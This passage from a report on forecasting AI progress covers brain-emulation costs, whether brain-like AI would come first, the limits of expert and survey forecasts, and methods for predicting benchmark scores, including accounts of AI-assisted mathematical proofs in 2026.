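The size and data figures in this table come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The costs are calculated at $100 per neuron, roughly what each traced neuron costs in recent zebrafish projects, and at $1 per neuron, which *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects for about 2030.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
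| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | 420–460 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Raw images at 10 nm | 80 terabytes | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | 2–2.8 zettabytes (2–2.8 billion terabytes) |
| Cost at $100 a neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Cost at $1 a neuron | $140,000 | $70 million | $86 billion |

The cost of imaging a brain depends on its volume, and a mouse neuron takes up about 20 times as much tissue as a fly neuron, while a human neuron takes up nearly 50 times as much. Multiplying the cost per neuron in flies or young fish by the number of neurons in a mammal's brain would therefore underestimate the cost of imaging it, so prices achieved in those small animals will not carry over directly to mammals.

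The forum post estimates that scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would take about 190,000 years of microscope time and cost around $100 billion. An alternative is to soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to many times its original size, which makes the synapses visible under cheaper light microscopes. The post estimates this would cost perhaps $4 billion, but only if someone combines the best existing gel method with much faster optics, which nobody has yet done at the required resolution.

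### Whether effort is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over AI as a goal because it seemed achievable by extending existing technology, whereas nobody could measure how far AI was from success. If they were right, this route needs more work and money but no unexpected idea, and its milestones should be easier to foresee.

In scanning and tracing, researchers can count the neurons they have mapped and calculate the cost of each, and they know what a complete map would look like. The overview of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. It identifies the bottleneck as experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms, which seems like a problem that money could solve.

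For mammals, though, researchers could not collect all the data however much money they had. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow individual cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres in a living mouse. Modellers would have to predict most neurons' behaviour from their structure and chemistry, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved challenge. They propose to learn the relationship in small animals, where researchers can measure all three, and then apply it to larger ones. But many of the worm's neurons use graded signals instead of the all-or-nothing pulses common in mammals, so a relationship learned in worms might not hold in mice.

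How synapses change is a bigger unknown. A model with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn. To discover the rules, researchers would like to watch the same synapses in a living brain for days, but the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine them at different times. The forum post estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed. Small errors might matter, since drugs that slightly alter brain chemistry can change a person's mood or memory.

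Sandberg and Bostrom's claim is therefore convincing for mapping a brain, but much less so for turning the map into a working emulation. A laboratory could finish a mouse connectome on schedule and still have no idea when an emulation based on it would work.

### The genome argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that people will build brain-like AI long before they can emulate a brain. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he argues that about 96 percent of the brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, learns from scratch during life. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, is largely built in and supplies drives such as hunger and curiosity, which steer the learning. On this view, an adult brain resembles a trained neural network, and an engineer who wants to build a similar system needs the training method and suitable drives, but not the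 billions of details that training produced.

The size of the genome supports this picture:

1. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons and 164 trillion synapses. It takes 34 bits to specify one neuron out of 16 billion, so a list of where every synapse leads would fill about 700 terabytes.
2. The genome's 750 megabytes could hold only about a millionth of that list, so it must contain rules for growing and changing the connections instead.
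3. Those rules must be compact, so researchers might discover them without copying anyone's brain.

Experimental evidence also suggests that the cortex is a general learner. Around 2000, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That area developed cells that responded to the orientation of lines, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets behaved as if they could see with it.

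But a small genome does not prove that brains rely mostly on learning. Rules for growth can produce elaborate wiring without any learning, for instance by making every cell of one type connect to nearby cells of another. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador used the same mismatch in size to argue that innate structure is important. Most animals have little time to learn before they must feed and escape from predators, so evolution had to compress useful wiring into the genome. If Zador is right, the genome contains a lot of design that a general learning rule would lack.

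Flies fit Zador's account better. A list of where each of a fly's 50 million synapses leads would take about 107 megabytes, two or three times what its genome holds, so modest compression would let the genome store it. Mineault points out that wiring drives function in flies, whereas much of the function of the mammalian cortex comes from learning. This also limits what the fly models can show about people. Shiu's model could do without learning because so much of a fly's behaviour is innate, but a model of a human brain that could not learn would lack the ability that matters most for AGI.

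A compact rule can also be hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess. The genome's 750 megabytes would fill more than ten million lines of code, though much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. The rules may also depend on the chemistry of living cells, which an engineer would have to replace with something else.

Finally, the argument doesn't show that the brain's method is better than the one developers already use. The code that defines and trains a transformer is also short, and the trained model is also enormous. The best reason to want the brain's method is that people learn from far less data than LLMs do, but this advantage might come from innate structure, the body or other people's teaching.

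### Why partial success might lead to AI first

A team trying to emulate a human brain would probably learn how to build a brain-like AI in the process. The team would need to know the rules by which synapses change to make an emulation work for more than a few minutes, and it would test those rules in mice before risking a human brain. The rules are mostly the same in everyone, although each person's wiring is different. Once the team knew them and the general layout of the cortex, it could build an artificial cortex in software and train it without scanning anyone. Engineers could also simplify it, speed it up and remove unnecessary parts, which they could not safely do to a copy of a person.

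A brain-like AI might learn like a human without wanting what humans want. Its developers would have to choose its drives, whereas an accurate emulation would have the same motives as the brain it copied. This is why Byrnes studies brain-like AI as a safety problem.

So far, brain maps have contributed little to AI. The fly brain contains a ring of neurons that works as a compass. Activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, and the wiring shows how this happens, which is the kind of discovery to expect if the argument is right. But the wiring of the fly's eye resembles a convolutional network, a design engineers had used for decades before anyone mapped that wiring. The forum post estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day. This figure is highly speculative, and it would be far too low if the research uncovered the brain's learning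 rule.

### The likely pace

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". The trend in costs gives no reason to expect it sooner. The cost of tracing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, halving roughly every five years. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve about every nine months. AI might cut the cost of tracing that fast, but slicing, staining and imaging are physical work. By contrast, the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete has recently doubled every few months.

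The difference in resources is just as large. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The forum post puts the field's budget in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions. A government could change this, but it would have to decide to soon for emulation to overtake extended LLMs.

AGI may well come first and make emulation possible. Even then, according to the forum post, a human emulation would take at least six months and probably more than a year, because chemical preparation takes weeks and a careful team would first have to succeed with mice.

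The next mapping milestones are a fully corrected zebrafish connectome, which Zanichelli and colleagues expected within a year or two of their 2025 report, and then a map of about 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. A more informative milestone would be an emulated fly that learns to avoid a smell after simulated electric shocks, as quickly as real flies do and without prior training on that task. This would show that researchers had found some of the rules of learning as well as the wiring. No published trend indicates when it might happen.

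Progress in brain-like AI is even harder to predict, because a small group could find a brain-like learning rule at any time, or no one may ever find one. A good test of such a rule would be to use it to train a system on only the 100 million words that a child hears or reads by age 13. If the system then used language about as well as a 13-year-old, that would be strong evidence that the brain's method is worth copying.

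## What makes a milestone foreseeable

People are much better at forecasting known kinds of work, such as mapping a brain, than new ideas, such as the discovery of the brain's learning rule. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, applied this distinction to AI as a whole. They separated predictions that assume AI will come from hard work and money, which they call "grind", from predictions that assume it needs insight, an unexpected new idea.

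Project managers estimate effort fairly well if they don't work on the project themselves. Video games take a lot of creative work and often come out late, but seldom extremely late. The best example of predictable progress is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. So many engineers contribute to it that their successes and failures average out.

A single insight is hard to predict because it has no average trend to extrapolate from. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859. Mathematicians seldom predicted when it would be proved, and its age suggested only that a proof was probably not close. An insight needed for AI would be even harder to predict, because mathematicians at least knew what they were trying to prove.

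This doesn't make effort-based forecasts more trustworthy, because they hold only if AI needs no insight, and the forecaster has to argue for that. Many of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala read came without this argument. The forecasters expected AI once computers matched the brain's operations per second, but didn't explain how anyone would know what program to run. Armstrong and Sotala thought brain emulation was one of the few plans for which somebody had made the argument.

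### Expert judgement and the 95 predictions

Psychologists have studied which tasks experts judge well. Armstrong and Sotala summarised the findings in a table, given here in slightly plainer words:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about it |
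| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| They can split the problem into parts | They cannot split it |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

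Feedback matters most in making a milestone foreseeable. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, whereas someone who predicted in 1970 that human-level AI would arrive by 2000 had to wait 30 years. Armstrong and Sotala found only one condition that clearly favours people who predict a date for AI, which is that everyone expects errors. Forecasters can improve their chances by splitting the problem up, making interim predictions, or turning their criteria into a simple formula, since such formulas often predict better than the experts whose criteria they use. A prediction of next year's benchmark score brings feedback within a year, which is a good reason to forecast milestones as well as AGI.

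Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint when the prediction was a range. The predicted dates were often 50 years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about such predictions. The first is that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The researchers could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second is that AI is always about 20 years away. The data fit this joke better, since 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 followed a similar pattern.

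Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion was that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, but it rested on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that marked 62 predictions as relying on expert intuition. They treated the other 33 as the work of non-experts, but these could include predictions by experts who had used a model or an argument. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had already repeated the original finding, so people still come across it. The correction does not change how much the predictions disagree, and if two forecasters give dates 50 years apart, at least one of them is badly wrong.

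### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which become rarer among larger numbers at a rate that mathematicians can estimate. As Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains, it means that the real distribution of primes never strays too far from the expected pattern. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is the standard estimate, the hypothesis is equivalent to

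|π(x) − li(x)| ≤ C √x log x

for some constant C. When x is a trillion, there are about 38 billion primes, but √x is only a million. Riemann himself expressed the hypothesis as a claim about where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero.

In August 2026 an unreleased Claude model raised the share of these zeros known to lie where Riemann expected from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. But Anthropic said it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof, and Scientific American judged the problem "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

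The successful approach was different and took about six weeks. Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the proof on 16 November.

The proof builds on work on an easier version of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Around 1970 Sergei Stepanov found a simple way to prove important cases of that version. His method counts points by constructing a polynomial that equals zero at each of them. If a polynomial of degree d has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, then N is at most d/m, so a large m gives a tight limit on the number of points. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

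Alpöge had found a way to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then proposed a chain of theta lifts as a substitute for the repeated zeros. Theta lifts are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain had √X links, each imitating one repetition of a zero. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

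Alpöge released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no ordinary paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day, although experts said in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that they could not make sense of Alpöge's outline of it. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035.

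### Whether search can replace insight

Armstrong and Sotala were right that nobody could predict the date. But the proof makes it harder to treat effort and insight as separate causes of progress. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching deeper than any person could. On this view, proving a theorem means finding one chain of reasoning from the axioms among an enormous number of possible ones, and a model that has read the literature of every field can explore more of them than any mathematician.

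Zador, a neuroscientist, used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29 percent of its links joined steps in different fields. Zador warns that software mapped the steps and links automatically. The Riemann proof is also 17 million lines long, which gives it more opportunities than a short proof to cross into other fields, so its breadth does not show how Claude found it.

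In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that the problem would probably need "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between two unconnected areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. But a wide search might find a new connection, so the same discovery could be an insight by Tao's standard and a product of search by Zador's.

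This result seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model, not just a mechanical search, and Quanta Magazine contrasts it with other recent AI results for that reason. Nobody has published a run in which Claude started without Alpöge's idea, so we can't tell how much computing power it would have taken to replace that idea.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight and understanding, and that this one has not. They have a point about mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked that day's AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put this one last. For forecasting, though, how a system finds the idea that makes a result possible matters more than whether people understand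 the result afterwards.

Search can make finding an insight depend on computing power only if someone has stated the question and the answer can be reliably checked. The Riemann hypothesis met both conditions unusually well, since Lean's library already contained a formal statement of it. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", including improvements to AI itself. Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

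An idea missing from AI would only partly meet the conditions. Researchers can state some of the gaps precisely. For instance, they could look for a learning method that produces a fluent language model from 100 million words, and a program could score each attempt. But each check would require a training run, and a method that works in a small network may fail in a large one, so a search for learning methods can try far fewer candidates than a search for proofs. If the missing ability is judgement about open-ended work, researchers have no reliable way to check the candidates.

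Nobody can predict when a particular problem will be solved, even if it is well stated and has a perfect checker, because nobody knows how much searching it needs. It may be easier to forecast results for a large group of problems, because individual successes and failures would average out, as they do in Moore's law. OpenAI's AI solved fewer than a tenth of the open problems it was given before the October release. If the company published the share of a fixed list of problems that each new model solved, forecasters could estimate how many the next model would solve, though not which ones.

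### Four kinds of milestone

How well anyone can forecast a milestone depends on whether somebody can state it in advance and whether a measured trend leads to it.

| Kind of milestone | Examples | What a forecaster can give |
|---|---|---|
| Stated and on a measured trend | A time horizon of one working month; tracing a neuron for $1 | A date with a margin of error, if the trend lasts |
| Stated but on no trend | Continual learning; a general household robot; until November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | A wide range of dates, based mostly on judgement |
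| Recognisable only once reached | An AI-made concept as useful to science as entropy | A rough chance that something similar happens in a given period |
| Not yet conceived | The missing idea, if nobody has had it | An allowance for surprises |

Even a measured trend can break, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing its robustness by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. Moore's law does well on this test because it seems to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson's forecast of the next economic revolution does badly because it relies on the dates of earlier revolutions, including farming and industry, and a different climate or a shortage of coal in Europe could have changed those dates.

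The time horizon probably falls in between. It would very likely have grown as long as companies kept adding computing power, but much of its recent pace came from RL on checkable problems. If companies had adopted that method two years later, the curve might look quite different. A forecaster should therefore extrapolate it over a shorter period than Moore's law.

Continual learning belongs in the second group only if someone defines a test for it, such as a year-long comparison between an agent and a frozen copy with the same notes. Without one, a company could add a notes file to its model and announce that it had reached the milestone. The general household robot needs an equally exact definition.

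A milestone can become foreseeable when somebody invents a good measure of progress toward it. METR created the first chart of time horizons, and by testing old models as well as new ones, it could draw a trend going back to 2019. An annual test of robots in unfamiliar homes could do the same for household work. But the measure has to track the kind of progress that leads to the milestone. The share of zeros that mathematicians had located rose sharply in August 2026, but the final proof used other methods, so the rise could not have helped anyone predict when the proof would come.

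The missing idea is hard to place because somebody may already have published it, and a forecaster cannot tell beforehand whether they have. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer mainly as a better design for machine translation. Its importance for general AI became clear only after other people had trained much larger versions. If LeCun's or Sutton's proposals are correct, the missing idea is in the third group, and the remaining work is to build a system that proves it. If the idea does not exist yet, it is in the fourth group.

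### Why abilities are harder to forecast than prediction error

A language model's prediction error can be forecast. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error before training finished, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. The error changes smoothly in part because it is an average over an enormous number of tokens. A particular ability, such as adding numbers, may affect only a tiny fraction of those tokens, so it can improve a lot while the average barely moves.

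In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of "emergent abilities", which they defined as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On this definition, nobody could predict such an ability by extending the results of small models. For example, the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got about 80 percent of three-digit additions right, while the next largest, with 13 billion, got fewer than 10 percent.

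Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came largely from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has four digits and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability

p⁴

If errors on each digit are independent, a model that gets each digit of a four-digit answer right 50 percent of the time will get the whole answer right about 6 percent of the time. At 95 percent per digit, that rises to about 81 percent. Steady improvement on single digits can therefore look like a sudden leap if only fully correct answers count. Schaeffer and colleagues found smoother curves when they gave partial credit. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of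 which gives partial credit.

This explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly, but it only partly solves the forecasting problem. People usually care whether the whole answer is right, and in long tasks a small error in forecasting the success rate per step becomes a large error in forecasting that result. Over 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time succeeds on 13 percent of tasks, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time succeeds on 37 percent.

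### Predicting task scores

Researchers now often predict a score in two stages. They first use small models to forecast L, the error that a larger model will make when predicting the correct answers to a test. They then convert L into a score with an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

score = g + (s − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here g is the score from guessing and s is the highest score the curve allows. L₀ is the error at which a model scores halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply the score changes around that point.

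The formula also explains when the method fails. On a test with four options per question, a model can score 25 percent by guessing. If every small model scores 25 percent, they are all on the flat part of the curve, and a forecaster can't tell from their scores where it starts to rise. A forecaster can estimate L₀ only after some model has begun to score higher than guessing would.

Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (2025) tested a version of this method on two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their small models used 1 percent of the computing power needed for the two larger models. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions were within 2 percentage points of the real scores. On four others, where scores were often noisier, the average error was 6.9 points.

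Other results from 2025 are less encouraging. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published data and found predictable scaling in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. In a later study of multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to changes in the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. If the probability of the right answer rises from 20 to 30 percent, but that of one wrong answer rises from 25 to 35 percent, the model still chooses the wrong one. A forecaster therefore has to predict both changes to predict the score.

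All of these methods concern pretraining, but much of the recent progress has come from RL. In October 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues at Meta and several universities reported experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time in total. They found that success on practice problems also follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, and C is the computing power spent on it. A is the ceiling that further training approaches, M is the computing power needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of one run, and it correctly predicted the result at 100,000 hours. Such a prediction is useful to a company deciding whether to continue a run, but this one covered only a doubling of the training hours. The test problems were also like the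 training problems, so the prediction did not test whether the skill would carry over to other work.

Forecasters outside the companies can extrapolate from the scores of released models. In February 2025 Govind Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best score then was about 81 percent, so the forecast was slightly too high. This milestone belongs in the first group because the test was already widely used and its scores were rising.

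Results from 2026 show similar limits. Zholus and colleagues could forecast their robot models' prediction errors, but not when each skill would appear. Forecasts can also be wrong because of the software around a model. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on an adapter, which no curve fitted to the model's training could have taken into account.

All these methods need earlier results from similar systems, which is why Genewein and colleagues single out scaling as the only one of their four pathways beyond AGI that forecasters can extrapolate. A new paradigm on the way to AGI would also lack such results, so forecasters could not fit a curve until its first few models existed. By then, the hardest event to predict, the invention of the paradigm, would already have happened.

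## How forecasts of AI milestones have turned out

Several groups have asked researchers and experienced forecasters when AI would reach specific milestones, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check the answers. They were roughly right about tests whose scores were already rising. Progress in language, mathematics and programming mostly came sooner than they expected, while some physical milestones, such as folding laundry, have taken longer.

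### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest record of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, in which 352 researchers (21 percent of those contacted) estimated when 32 milestones would be feasible. They expected 20 of the 32 to become feasible within ten years.

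The blogger Scott Alexander graded these forecasts in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted six milestones that came early and six that came late, and concluded that the researchers had been "just right". AI wrote simple Python programs five years early, and it won at poker and wrote good school history essays in the years predicted. It was late at folding laundry, phone banking and the video game Angry Birds. The count is a little generous, because his table includes three more milestones that came up to a year late.

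AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022 with mostly new respondents, who did much worse. AI had met nine of the milestones by the time Alexander wrote, all of them earlier than the 2022 group predicted. The group had given eight of them less than a 10 percent chance of happening so soon. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that the respondents had put four to ten years away. They expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019.

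Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible task, whatever the current date. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years later if respondents had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same dates. The good results of 2016 may therefore be partly due to luck.

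Mathematics was the main exception, because researchers moved those forecasts to much earlier dates. In 2016 they expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard contest for university students, in 2051. By 2022 they expected it in 2027. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The 2016 group also expected that AI would not routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals until 2066. OpenAI's solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026 come close to that, though the milestone also required AI to choose the theorems. The largest errors of the 2016 survey were in mathematics, but nobody could see them yet when Alexander graded it.

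Survey respondents also forecast two more general dates, and Grace and colleagues compare their answers across three rounds. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Round | Machines better at every task | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

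Every round of the survey has shown a gap between the answers to two nearly identical questions. The forecast dates also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, half of the respondents named the years by which machines would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of doing every task better than people. The other half estimated the probability for given years. The first group's forecast reached 50 percent after 17 years, and the second group's after 34.

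These general dates do not seem to follow from the specific ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for "every task" moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar pattern among some of the 2016 respondents, who were surveyed again in 2019. They expected several near-term milestones sooner than before but human-level AI later, in 2076 instead of 2062, though the shift for human-level AI could be chance. If forecasters don't base their AGI dates on the milestones leading to it, a good record on milestones is little reason to trust those dates.

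A newer survey round, from 2024, appears in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". AI Impacts, which organised the surveys, defends the sampling in its *FAQ* but says of all the rounds that "there seems little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable".

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

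In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and some shorter-term events. They included experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes became known.

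Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
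| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models raised all four results, so the misses are closer to one large mistake about the pace of progress than to four separate ones. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 500 for all four outcomes by the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters', but these odds are too low because they treat the outcomes as independent.

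The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The experts' advantage on AI disappeared in the overall results partly because they also expected more progress in climate technology, where they were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had predicted $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

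Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, so extending the trend would not necessarily have predicted the Olympiad result. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still did not beat trend extrapolation.

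### Forecasts one year ahead

Forecasters do better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, who predicted results for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
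| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and only the Cybench forecast was off by as much as 20 points. The revenue forecast was the least accurate. The survey gave an out-of-date starting figure, but many respondents also underestimated growth, assuming that revenue would grow two- to threefold when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, the growth they assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion.

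Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030, and their forecasts for 2025 were no more accurate than those of the forecasters who expected it later. In the persuasion tournament, too, accuracy on short-term questions was not clearly related to people's views about long-term risks. Forecasters' short-term accuracy therefore does not show who is right about AGI.

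### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same panel every month to track how its members' views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

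Some of the panel's forecasts have already failed. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030, but in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the test's hardest tier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports another miss, on a test of programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, but a model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. This miss is smaller than the percentages suggest, because the test had only 15 problems, as a commenter pointed out. The model solved five, and the forecast for 2026 amounted to about two.

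In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, which then stood at 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That forecast implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, the long-run rate since 2019, although recent models had been improving faster. Before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

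The panel expected progress to slow after that. Its median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, whereas it would get there in autumn 2027 if it kept doubling every seven months. Superforecasters expected it in 2028 and the public in 2037. Naam's estimate for September 2026 was already 26.7 hours, though it did not come from METR's own tests.

The same survey included a question about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 (25 percent chance by 2039, 75 percent by 2065), and superforecasters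 expect it in 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two figures gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches one half in about 2057. These estimates are rough because the medians may come from different people. The question also concerns when the panel will agree, which could be some years after the system exists.

Such wording also mattered in an earlier result. The institute first reported that experts saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, objected that the question had asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. The institute later revised its report.

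### The Navier–Stokes problem

In autumn 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these mathematical problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them on 8 September 2026.

The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

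∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

- u is the fluid's velocity at each point, and the left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves along.
- p is the pressure, which pushes fluid from high to low pressure.
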